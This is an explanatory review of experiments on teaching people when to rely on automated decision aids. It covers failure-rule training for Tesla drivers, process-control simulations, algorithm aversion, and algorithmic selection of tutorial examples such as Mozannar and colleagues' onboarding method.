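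The participants were 47 students with driving licences but no experience of self-driving cars. Half learned the two lane rules and half learned the two rules about caution. Each student studied two cards and answered eight practice questions about video clips. For the last four, they also had to work out which of the two rules applied.

Everyone then watched 12 test clips, three for each of the four rules. The clips lasted 15 to 25 seconds and froze at a critical moment. In one, the Tesla was driving in the middle of an unmarked road when another car turned towards it. Students predicted in writing what would happen next, and two people scored the answers. Each student's results on the two rules they hadn't been taught served as the comparison.

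Students scored 30% higher on the rules they had learned. Linja's wording could mean 30 percentage points or a relative gain, such as a rise from 50% to 65%. The statistical test suggests percentage points. Linja reports a chi-square value of 52.6, which compares the difference with random variation. With 563 answers split about equally between trained and untrained rules, a rise from 45% to 75% would give a value of about 53, while a rise from 50% to 65% would give only about 13. This check is rough because it treats each student's 12 answers as independent. A relative gain of 30% could also fit, but only if students were right nearly three quarters of the time on the rules they hadn't learned.

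Either way, the effect is large, but the study compared the training only with no training, not with a one-sentence warning. Linja also chose the clips to illustrate the rules and added text or outlines to some of them to point out details that a driver in traffic has to notice without help. The study measured only prediction, not whether drivers would take over at the right moments.

### Why trust fell

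The students filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire before the training, after it and after the test. Their mean rating fell from 3.07 to 2.87 and then to 2.70. Linja describes a five-point scale in the text but gives the range as 1 to 6 in the results table. The final rating is below the midpoint of either scale, but the first is slightly above the midpoint of a five-point scale (3) and below that of a six-point scale (3.5). The total drop was less than a tenth of the range on either scale.

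The parts of the questionnaire did not all change in the same way:

| Part of the questionnaire | Before training | After training | After test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and competence | 3.10 | 2.73 | 2.55 |
| Understanding and predictability | 3.11 | 3.23 | 2.99 |
| Familiarity | 2.77 | 2.36 | 2.22 |
| Intention of the developers | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.47 |

After the training, students rated the car as less competent but slightly more predictable, which is roughly what a lesson about failures should achieve. However, the rise in predictability disappeared after the test. The students' ratings of the developers' intentions did not change significantly at any point.

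Linja suggests that trust fell because the lesson showed the car making mistakes and because the test included two rules that students had not learned. Some students said in interviews that the unfamiliar rules had surprised them and made them realise how much they didn't know. The test clips may also have lowered trust by showing more strange driving.

The study can't separate these causes, because every student received training. A group that took the test and answered the same questionnaires without a lesson would show how much trust falls anyway. Another group could get a lesson of the same length that showed mostly successful driving.

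Trust fell by 10% among students with above-average test scores and by 14% among the others, and the study found no significant relationship between trust and test scores. It's unclear whether the lower trust was better calibrated, because there was no measured failure rate to compare the ratings with. Of 13 students who were also interviewed, five said the training made them less likely to buy such a car, four said more likely and four said it made no difference.

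### Evidence beyond the dissertation

No independent team appears to have repeated these studies. The closest later work, from the same university, is Mamun and Mueller's *The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings of Tesla* (2023). In two laboratory experiments, people who received training based on drivers' forum posts were better at anticipating and recognising dangerous situations in simulated driving. This supports using drivers' reports as teaching material, but the experiments didn't test rule cards or compare stated rules with examples.

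Training can also fail because people don't take it. AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) summarises research showing that formal instruction improves drivers' understanding of partly automated cars, but that most drivers neither seek nor receive it and learn mainly by trial and error. Linja's students got course credit for taking part, and in the digit studies they couldn't skip past a rule card for the first minute. Car owners have no similar incentive or enforced wait, so a few short cards might reach more of them than a 45-minute course would.

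## How meeting failures in training changes trust and checking

The students in Linja's study trusted Tesla's software less after studying its mistakes. A user who trusts an aid less may check its advice more carefully, or may stop using it even though it does better than the user would alone. Experiments have found both effects. Which one occurs seems to depend largely on whether users can check the advice before acting on it.

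### A warning compared with an experience

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system to test whether experiencing an aid's failure adds anything to a warning that it can fail. The system normally regulates oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions automatically. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, gives a diagnosis and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. The operator also has to do two smaller tasks at the same time, such as writing down a reading every minute.

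This aid can miss a fault and raise no alarm, or it can raise an alarm but give the wrong diagnosis. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied training on missed faults with 24 engineering students. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

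In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. While no alarm was showing, the students who had experienced failures looked up information 19 times a minute, compared with 14 times for those who had only been warned. The aid then missed the tenth fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of the others. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%.

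The warned students therefore learned about as much from one real failure as the others had learned from the training. The training's advantage was that its failures did no damage. This matters a lot if the first missed fault at work could kill someone, and much less if mistakes do little harm and users find out about them quickly.

However, seeing the aid miss faults did not protect the students against wrong diagnoses. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only received a warning, but they did not look harder for faults while the aid reported none.

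A later experiment with a similar simulation left a week between training and testing. Each of the 45 participants trained with an aid that was fully reliable, one that missed faults, or one that misdiagnosed them. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis in the test. They may have learned that the aid could miss faults but that its diagnoses were correct, as was the case in training. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the three-hour test.

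In Lee and See's terms, these trainees' trust had high specificity, because they distrusted only the function that had failed. This is desirable, but it also means that showing trainees one dramatic failure is not enough. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function of an aid and the ways each can fail.

### What remains after trust recovers

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used the same kind of simulation to study how long the effect of a failure lasts. Eighty-eight engineering students first learned to diagnose faults without help and passed a test. They then received the aid and a warning that it was highly reliable but not perfect and that they should always check its diagnoses.

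For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The numbers of students who followed this last diagnosis were:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

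This result depends on 11 people. If one more student with an early failure had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. But in the groups that worked with the aid for longer, students who had experienced an early failure also checked more. They looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide.

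The students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they went on checking almost everything even after it recovered. This is close to what a trainer would want from people using a good aid. However, the session lasted only two hours, and the habit of checking may not last through a year at work.

One of the two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also found that failures had stronger effects than good experiences.

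### Telling users when the aid is unreliable

The warnings in the Berlin experiments were general, so they gave students no reason to check one diagnosis more carefully than another. With a more specific warning, users know where to look.

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested the effect of warning air traffic controllers about a tool's weakness. The controllers used the tool to look for aircraft on conflicting courses. It was very reliable in normal traffic, but less so when some aircraft left their flight plans. The group that learned about this weakness beforehand trusted the tool less in those situations, but performed no better overall. They reported more of the real conflicts and also more conflicts that did not exist, so the training had made them more willing to report a conflict but no better at recognising one.

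The trained controllers were also generally more likely to accept the tool's judgements without question, which Masalonis considered mostly appropriate. Knowing where a tool is weak may make people more comfortable relying on it elsewhere. That saves effort but is risky if the training left out a weakness.

In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) later gave 16 novices a simplified version of another air traffic task. Participants had four minutes to reroute five flights around bad weather, choosing the best of six routes for each. In most scenarios, a tool recommended one or three routes. Its recommendations included the best route for four of the five flights when it was reliable and for none when it was unreliable.

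All participants knew that the tool's reliability would vary. Half also saw three slides explaining that one version of the tool worked well for eastbound flights and the other for westbound flights, and they kept a reference card with this rule. All participants could see the version and flight direction before each scenario, but only the trained group knew which combinations worked well.

The trained group scored higher when participants had many side tasks. With few side tasks, the two groups did equally well, presumably because everyone had time to compare the routes themselves. Trained participants also reported a bigger difference between their reliance on the tool in reliable scenarios and in unreliable ones. A rule about when an aid fails may therefore be most useful to people who don't have time to check everything.

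The experiment's conditions favoured training, though, because the rule was exact and participants had it in front of them. Unreliable recommendations were also mild failures, since the tool still usually offered the second- or third-best route.

### When people abandon a good aid

The main objection to showing users an aid's failures comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The title refers to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Five studies in the paper showed that this tendency becomes stronger after people have watched the algorithm make forecasts.

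In the first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the results, some saw the model's forecasts and results, some did both, and some did neither. All participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

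The model was more accurate than the participants. Among those who saw both sets of practice forecasts, its average error was 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for their own. But people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them.

People also judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 without practice and 2.5 after seeing only its forecasts. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Later studies found the same pattern when the model made about half as much error as the participants, and when people chose between the model and a stranger.

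A tutorial full of failure cases could have this effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, each person who learns the pattern makes 75 more correct decisions than they would by always following the aid, and each person who abandons the aid makes 100 fewer. If everyone would otherwise have followed the aid, the tutorial does more harm than good when more than three people abandon the aid for every four who learn the pattern.

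There are reasons to expect fewer users to abandon an aid after a good tutorial than in these studies. The model of student performance looked inaccurate even though it was the best forecaster available. Its predictions would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so they came within five percentiles only about 18% of the time. Participants saw many misses and learned nothing about which students' performance the model was likely to predict poorly. They also had to accept or reject the model for all ten students at once, so they could not reject only the predictions they distrusted.

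They couldn't check a forecast either. An operator in the life-support simulation who doubted a diagnosis could check it against the flow rates, but an admissions officer who doubts a forecast can't look up how the applicant will be doing in two years, and can only use the forecast anyway or replace it with another guess. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the Berlin results and those of Dietvorst and colleagues, although no experiment described here varied it directly.

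### Whether an explanation restores deserved trust

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) offer a possible reply to this objection in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*. They again used a detector that looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. After seeing the detector make mistakes, participants distrusted it even when it was reliable. Participants who had learned why it might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more.

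The explanation was that the detector reacts to human-like shapes, which other things, such as the shadow of a tree, can also have. This makes an error seem understandable instead of a sign that the machine is broken. But people can't learn from it how often shadows cause errors, since both an excellent detector and a terrible one could have this weakness.

The explanation raised trust and reliance even when the detector's performance did not justify them. The experiment shows that explaining an aid's errors can keep people from abandoning it, but does not ensure that they will rely on it appropriately. A lesson that explains an error should also give the aid's actual error rate and a cue for recognising similar cases. For the detector, learners could practise on photographs with and without tree shadows and see how often it was right on each kind.

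Giving people some control may also make them less likely to abandon a decision aid. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The workaround in the newsroom lesson, where editors delete a copied report and read the new estimate, gives them this kind of control. It also corrects a known error, whereas adjusting a forecast by feel may make it worse.

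### The order of successes and failures

Reichenbach and colleagues put the failure at the start of the session, before a long run of correct advice. Nourani, Roy and colleagues studied the effect of order more directly in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021). Their participants used a video-analysis AI tool and encountered either its strengths or its weaknesses first.

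Participants who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes because they accepted too much of its advice, but they formed a more accurate idea of what it could do well. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes by relying more on themselves, but they underestimated the tool. Which order researchers prefer may therefore depend on whether they measure only task performance or only people's mental models.

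Users can rely on themselves only if they can do the task. In an earlier experiment, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) compared novices with people who knew the subject. Early errors reduced the knowledgeable users' trust for the rest of the session. When knowledgeable users saw correct answers first, they adjusted their trust to the system's performance better. Novices relied on the system too much because they did not know enough to recognise its errors.

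This suggests starting a tutorial with a success, as the newsroom lesson does, but not with a long series of them. The case for a long run of ordinary successes is stronger after the failures. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, about 20 correct diagnoses restored trust without reducing how much participants checked.

### How many failures to show

A lesson needs more failures than users would normally meet. If an aid is right 95% of the time, 20 randomly chosen cases will contain one error on average, and about a third of these sets will contain none. But learners also use the cases to estimate how good the aid is, even if the lesson's author doesn't want them to.

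Telling users how accurate the aid is helps only partly. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people's trust depended on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and that the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated accuracy.

Suppose a learner hears that an aid is 80% accurate, and gives this statement as much weight as having seen 20 cases, 16 of them right. The lesson then shows 20 more cases, 10 of them failures. If the learner adds the two sets together, the aid has been right in 26 of 40 cases, or 65%. A learner who is right 70% of the time without the aid would conclude that it is worse than they are and stop following it, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

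Learners go wrong when they treat the cases selected for a lesson as a fair sample. The lesson's author should therefore say that it contains extra failures, and repeat the aid's real accuracy next to them. A practice session with a realistic share of errors can then show learners how the aid performs in ordinary use. This session should be fairly long, because small samples can also mislead. If an aid is 80% accurate, about one learner in eight will see it get six or fewer of ten random cases right, and about one in nine will see it get all ten right.

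People don't necessarily become more cautious in proportion to the number of failures they see. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment with an AI drawing tool, people's bids fell furthest short of the tool's value when it had failed only once in ten attempts. Every participant saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't show how much of this caution came from the first failure.

Heavy exposure to failures may also have little lasting effect on behaviour. In another process-control experiment, 40 people trained for three hours on a system that was either completely reliable or reliable only half the time. In the test that followed, the reliability of the training system made little difference to their performance or to how carefully they checked the system.

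### Showing users their own mistakes

People decide whether to follow an aid by comparing it with themselves, so a lesson about the aid covers only half of the comparison. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju studied the other half, how people judge their own ability, in *Knowing About Knowing*, a logical reasoning experiment with 249 participants. Participants who overestimated their own performance tended to reject too much of the AI system's advice.

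A tutorial that showed people their own mistakes made their estimates of their performance more accurate. It also improved reliance on the decision aid among people who had overestimated themselves, but may have worsened it among those who had underestimated themselves.

The earlier example suggests how this could happen. On the rare cases, the user is right 70% of the time and the aid 45%, so the user should ignore the aid. A user who overestimates their own accuracy at 85% will ignore it, and so will a less confident user who estimates 60%. Suppose both then see a series of their own mistakes, and the less confident user's estimate falls to 40%, below the aid's accuracy. That user will start to follow the aid on the rare cases, and their correct decisions will fall from 210 to 135 out of 300.

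This is only one possible explanation. People who doubt their own ability could instead learn from the tutorial that they are better than they thought, and then reject good advice too. Either way, learners with different opinions of their own ability need different lessons. A tutorial could ask people to estimate their score on a few practice problems and then show them the real one. Those who guessed too high would then review their mistakes, while those who guessed too low would benefit more from cases in which they were right and the aid was wrong.

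### Knowing about a failure and watching for it

A user can follow wrong advice because they don't know the aid makes this kind of mistake, or because they know but aren't watching for it. Most lessons with rules and examples address the lack of knowledge. In the Berlin experiments, everyone knew the aid could fail and how to check it, yet 80% of the students who had received only a warning did not notice the first fault the aid missed.

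*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, describes complacency as a problem of attention that occurs when people do several tasks at once and the automated task competes with the manual ones. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. In 2026, Raffi Krikorian, who once led Uber's work on self-driving cars, described a crash in a car that was driving itself.

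The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent errors caused by relying on an aid. This is too pessimistic if it means that training is useless. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, one early failure reduced the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. But some students still followed it, and it is hard to see how more information about the aid would have helped all of them.

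Reichenbach and colleagues looked at the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked every reading they needed. The other five had, but when the researchers asked them immediately afterwards, four could not correctly say what they had seen. Three of these four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, though it had been much too low. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed it anyway, without giving a clear reason.

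Those four students would look careful in a record of their mouse clicks. They kept checking but had stopped taking in the results. A rule such as "always check the flow rate" would not have helped them, because they did check it. It might help more to make users state what they expect before they look, or type in the reading instead of just opening it.

Deliberate failures can also be inserted into real work. Airport X-ray machines, for example, sometimes add images of fictional weapons to scans of real luggage, then show screeners whether they caught them. A decision aid could occasionally give a wrong recommendation in the same way, as long as it revealed the error before anyone acted on it. Users would have to know about the practice in advance, and it might make them trust the aid less.

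Researchers can test separately whether people know when an aid is likely to fail and whether they watch for failures while using it. To test knowledge, they can give people plenty of time and ask them to predict which cases the aid will get wrong. To test watching, they can give the same people a heavy workload and a long run of correct advice before the aid fails. Someone who predicts the failures well but follows the wrong advice under pressure would probably benefit more from a lighter workload, or a screen that makes the important reading harder to overlook, than from another lesson about the aid.

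## Choosing the teaching examples by algorithm

In most of the lessons described so far, a person looked through an aid's errors and picked the cases to show, as Linja did for the handwritten digits. An algorithm can search thousands of past cases and repeat the search whenever developers update the aid. But it needs an exact definition of a good example, which requires a mathematical model of what people learn from one.

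### Practice on seven hand-picked questions

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a neural network that answers questions about pictures. They hand-picked seven questions that covered different skills, such as what colour an umbrella is or whether it is raining, but drew the pictures at random. Each participant worked on one question with 100 pictures, using the first 50 for practice and the last 50 as a test.

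The network was predictable in some ways. When someone asked what colour the grass was, it tended to name the most prominent colour in the picture, even if the picture contained no grass. It was also bad at counting people in a crowd.

The 280 online workers did one of two tasks. In the easier one, they predicted whether the network would answer correctly. Someone who always said yes would have been right 58% of the time, and workers who got no feedback were right 63% of the time. Feedback after each practice picture raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points. In the harder task, workers had to predict the network's exact answer out of 1,000 possibilities, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%. Always giving the network's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%, so the workers who got feedback had learned more than which answer was most common.

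Some workers also saw explanations, such as a map of the parts of the picture that influenced the answer. The explanations made no significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

People can therefore learn an opaque system's habits from random cases, at least when they practise on 50 of them and the question never changes. But someone who uses an aid for hundreds of kinds of question can't practise on 50 cases of each. An algorithm would be useful if it could get a similar result from about ten well-chosen cases.

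### Examples that cover what the aid has learned

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried this with fake hotel reviews. Real guests wrote half of the 1,600 reviews, and online workers who had only imagined a stay wrote the other half. A simple classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, identified the fakes with 86% accuracy.

The tutorial had ten examples. For each one, participants judged the review themselves, then saw the right answer and the classifier's answer. The ten words that most influenced the classifier were highlighted in green (for genuine) or red (for fake).

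SP-LIME, one of the algorithms that chose the examples, is designed to cover as many of the classifier's important words as possible. It calculates a word's importance as the square root of its total weight across all reviews. It then scores a set of examples by adding up the importance of every word highlighted in at least one of them.

Suppose "Chicago" has an importance of 5, "my" 4, "bathroom" 3 and "location" 2 (invented numbers). One review highlights "Chicago" and "my", another "Chicago" and "bathroom", and a third "bathroom" and "location". The algorithm starts with the first review, whose words total 9. The second review would now add only 3, because the set already covers "Chicago", so the algorithm picks the third, which adds 5.

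The other algorithm used spaced repetition, the principle that people remember things better if they see them again after a gap. It counted a word only if it appeared in two examples at least three places apart.

In the first experiment, 480 people took one of five tutorials or none, and then judged 20 new reviews without help from the classifier. Accuracy was about 60% after every tutorial, somewhat higher than without one. Only random examples and a list of written guidelines improved accuracy significantly over no training. The examples chosen by the algorithms were no better than random ones. The tutorial that combined the guidelines with spaced repetition was the most popular, and 90% of the participants who took it called it useful, but they were no more accurate than the others.

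Both algorithms chose reviews that represented the classifier well, without accounting for what people already knew or where the classifier went wrong. The classifier happened to be right on all ten tutorial examples, so the tutorial contained no failure cases and could hardly teach people when to reject the classifier's advice. Lai and colleagues mainly wanted to make people better at spotting fake reviews.

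The highlights also didn't explain why a word mattered. In a smaller study with interviews, all 12 participants who saw selected examples were confused about this. "Chicago" suggests a review is fake because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of describing particular places in the hotel. Someone would need to know this reason, and not just that "Chicago" means fake, to guess that the clue may fail in a review that compares a New York hotel with one in Chicago.

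In a second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial, and most participants also had help from the classifier during the test. Coloured highlights raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the classifier's verdict, with or without a statement that the classifier was about 86% accurate, did not significantly improve accuracy further. Participants who saw the verdicts would have done much better by accepting all of them. In a third experiment, tutorials also helped people who had highlights during the test, and highlights from the simple classifier helped more than those from a more accurate neural network.

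### A model of what one example teaches

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, by Hussein Mozannar, Arvind Satyanarayan and David Sontag, chooses examples by how much they should improve the user's decisions about when to rely on the aid. It treats each decision as a choice between following the aid and answering alone. Let *r* be 1 if the user follows the aid on a case and 0 if not. The joint loss is then

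*L* = average of [*r* × aid's loss + (1 − *r*) × user's loss]

In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. The aid's errors count only on cases where the user follows it, and the user's own errors count only on the other cases. If users would never follow the aid on some kind of case, its errors there do no harm, so a lesson about them would be wasted.

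In this model, users start with a habit, such as following the aid whenever they think their own answer is likely to be wrong. Each example changes the habit only for similar cases. This idea comes from psychological research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar experiences, much as a "nearest-neighbour" program classifies a new item by the stored items closest to it.

An example has a lesson ("follow" or "don't follow") and a radius, which sets how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. If several examples apply, the user acts on the lesson with the greater total similarity. Suppose a new case has a similarity of 0.9 to an example that taught "follow", and of 0.6 and 0.5 to two examples that taught "don't follow". The user will not follow the aid, because the two "don't follow" similarities add up to 1.1, which is more than 0.9. If no example applies, the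 user acts on their old habit.

To use the model, the algorithm needs past cases with known answers, an estimate of how often the user gets each one wrong, and a measure of how similar the cases are. The similarity measure can use a neural network that turns each text or picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar items.

The algorithm first works out the right lesson for each case, which is "follow" if the aid's expected loss is no greater than the user's. It then tries every case as an example, with every possible radius, and picks the combination that reduces the joint loss most. It repeats this search until it has enough examples. The method is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next example without planning ahead.

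The radius must satisfy a consistency limit, α (alpha), which is the minimum share of cases inside it that must have the same right lesson as the example. With α = 1, the region can contain no exceptions, while α = 0 removes the limit.

When α is 1, each new example adds less the more examples there already are, as with the highlighted words. For problems of this kind, the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the reduction in loss that the best set of the same size would achieve. If users' old habit leads to 40 errors and the best nine examples would leave 10, the nine chosen by the greedy method would leave at most about 21. This guarantee applies only to learners who behave exactly as the model assumes.

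Real learners choose the radius themselves, so the tutorial tries to influence their choice with two contrasting cases. One is just inside the edge of the region and the other is just outside, and they teach opposite lessons. Learners first answer the main example and get feedback. They then see the contrasting cases and some typical words from the region, and write down a rule about when to rely on the aid.

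### One selection step

Suppose there are ten past cases of two types, and the user currently always follows the aid:

| | Aid right | User right | Errors when following the aid | Errors when answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (5 cases) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Type B (5 cases) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The user's habit leads to four errors, all on type B cases. A type A example would not reduce them, because it would teach the user to follow the aid on type A cases, which the user already does. A type B example whose radius covers its whole group would teach the user to answer those cases without the aid, reducing the errors from four to one. The algorithm therefore picks the type B example.

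Whether the algorithm may use the whole group depends on α. Suppose the aid's one right answer in type B is on the one case that the user gets wrong. "Don't follow" is then the right lesson for four of the five cases, so the group is 80% consistent and the algorithm can use all of it only if α is at most 0.8. If the user's one error were instead on a case that the aid also got wrong, the user and the aid would tie on two cases, with both wrong on that one and both right on another. The algorithm counts ties as "follow", so the group would be only 60% consistent, although the lesson would prevent just as many errors.

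A stricter limit can make the lessons more accurate, but it requires more of them. For example, the five type B cases might lie in a row, ordered by similarity, with the exception in the middle. With α = 1, an example at one end can cover only the two cases on that side, which reduces the errors from four to two. A second example at the other end reduces them to zero. With α = 0.8, one example covers all five cases and leaves one error. For a short tutorial, the looser limit may be the better choice, especially if people would struggle to recognise the exception.

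The best example also depends on the user's habit, so two people who use the same aid may need opposite lessons. Someone who never follows the aid makes two errors on type A and one on type B. For this user, the type B example changes nothing, while a type A example reduces the errors from three to one.

### The HotpotQA experiment

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tested the method with HotpotQA, a collection of questions that people answer by combining facts from Wikipedia passages. One of the best AI systems for this task was error-prone on only a few small groups of questions, so they simulated an aid that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as films or musicians, and always wrong on the others.

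The experiment had three groups of 50 online workers. One group studied nine examples chosen by the new algorithm, with contrasting pairs. The second group saw 18 examples chosen by SP-LIME, with highlighted words but no contrasting pairs, and answered nine of them. The third group had no lesson.

Everyone then answered 15 questions, of which the aid would get seven right and eight wrong. The two trained groups could answer a question themselves or press a button to leave it to the aid, without seeing its answer first. The untrained group did see the aid's answers. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well the words of an answer match those of the right answer:

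| | New algorithm | SP-LIME | No lesson, but aid's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions that participants answered | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions left to the aid | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share left to the aid | 55% | 45% | 49% |

People who took the new lesson did not score better overall than people who had no lesson, although the untrained group had the advantage of seeing the aid's answers. The trained group scored ten points higher on the questions they answered themselves, but seven points lower on those they left to the aid.

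The researchers also read the rules that participants had written. Only 25 of the 50 people in the new algorithm's group correctly identified where the aid errs, compared with 14 of 50 in the SP-LIME group. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, for example that the aid was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians. In the new algorithm's group, the 25 who wrote correct rules scored 62.8 overall, and the other 25 scored 53.5. This difference may exaggerate the benefit of learning the rules, because careful people are probably better at writing rules and at answering questions.

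Even those 25 people didn't use their rules consistently. The aid was either always right or always wrong on a topic, so someone who followed the right rules would have scored close to 100 on the questions about the lesson's topics that they left to the aid. These participants scored 53, hardly better than the 47 they could expect from choosing questions at random. Judging from the averages, they left to the aid about 61% of the questions it would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong. Their written rules were on the screen during the test, so forgetting doesn't explain this. They may have been tempted to leave questions to the aid because pressing the button saved them from reading the passage.

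The experiment can't show how much the choice of examples mattered, because the SP-LIME group got both different examples and a different presentation, without contrasting pairs. The algorithm also had no information about the workers' habits or abilities when it chose the examples, so the experiment did not test fitting the lesson to the user.

A group given random examples in the new format would have been a useful comparison, since random examples did as well as selected ones in the hotel study. Participants in *Learning to Trust* also learned to interpret an AI's confidence scores from cases that nobody had selected for teaching, but the pattern they had to learn was simple and visible on every trial. Careful selection should help more with patterns that rarely appear in a random sample.

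### Finding regions and describing them in words

Since half of the participants had failed to work out the right rules, the next version of the method generated the rules for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, first collected data on how people answered without the aid and when they relied on it. The algorithm could then compare the aid's answers with those of real users and look for cases where the users' habits led to mistakes.

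It searches for regions in the space of embeddings, each with a centre, a radius and a rule to follow or ignore the aid. The gain from a region is

gain = loss under users' present habit − loss if they apply the region's rule

The algorithm adds one region at a time. A region must contain enough cases to be worth teaching, but not so many that it becomes vague. The same rule must be right for most of its cases, and adding the region must produce a minimum gain. In one test, each region could contain between 1% and 20% of all cases, and the same rule had to be right for at least 80% of the cases in the region.

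A region in embedding space is a set of numbers, so a language model has to describe it in words. The model first gets short descriptions of 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside, and writes a summary. The algorithm then looks for the case outside the region that best fits the summary and the case inside that fits it worst. The language model gets these counterexamples and revises its summary.

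One region contained pictures of motorways at night without any cars. The first summary mentioned the night, the motorway and the weather, but not the empty road, because picture captions rarely mention what is missing. After the algorithm found a picture of a busy street at night, the revised summary included the lack of traffic. Examples from outside a region also help make summaries precise. For a set of pictures that all contained apples, the language model wrote "fruit" when it was given only those pictures, and "apple" when it could compare them with others.

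The training begins with a few practice cases and a card that gives the average accuracy of people and of the aid, and the aid's accuracy on some subgroups. For each region, learners then work on a case, find out whether they and the aid were right, and see the region's description and rule, how well people and the aid do there, and a gallery of further cases. At the end, they repeat the lesson for each region where they answered incorrectly.

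Mozannar and colleagues also tested the search for regions separately, using simulated people and aids with strengths and weaknesses planted in the data. The algorithm recovered the planted regions better than three other methods on most measures, but still poorly. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match, it scored 0.02 for road pictures, 0.07 for another collection of pictures and 0.17 for exam questions. A region that differs from the planted one can still be worth teaching if its rule improves decisions. In a separate test with road pictures, people who followed the rules exactly would have made errors on 17.8% of the pictures, compared with about 19% for the other methods.

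### The traffic-light experiment

The main experiment with people used blurred pictures taken from cars. Participants had to say whether there was a traffic light in each picture. The aid gave its answer and a confidence score, and drew a box around any traffic light it had found. Each condition had 50 participants, who judged 20 pictures:

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|
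| Aid alone | 79.0% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
| Person with aid, no lesson | 77.2% | 7.8 |
| Simpler lesson | 80.4% | 6.8 |
| Full lesson | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| Full lesson, then advice on each picture | 79.9% | 7.6 |
| Advice on each picture, no lesson | 81.4% | 8.7 |

The full lesson raised accuracy by 5.4 points over using the aid without a lesson. This was the only statistically significant improvement after the researchers corrected for testing several conditions. People who took the lesson also decided faster.

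Traffic lights were a good subject for such a lesson because people and the aid were about equally accurate. If their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the pictures, so choosing better between their answers could improve accuracy a lot.

It is less clear that the rules caused the improvement. The simpler lesson gave practice with feedback on cases from regions found by another algorithm, but no descriptions or rules, and it raised accuracy by 3.2 points. The full lesson raised it by 2.2 points more, a difference that could easily be chance given the margins of error. Because the simpler lesson's effect was not significant, the researchers conclude that familiarity with the task can't explain the full lesson's success, but they would need to compare the two lessons directly to support this.

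The lesson raised how often people pressed a button to use the aid's answer, from 16.5% to 25.5% of pictures. The published results don't separate the aid's right answers from its wrong ones, so it's unclear whether people relied on the aid more selectively.

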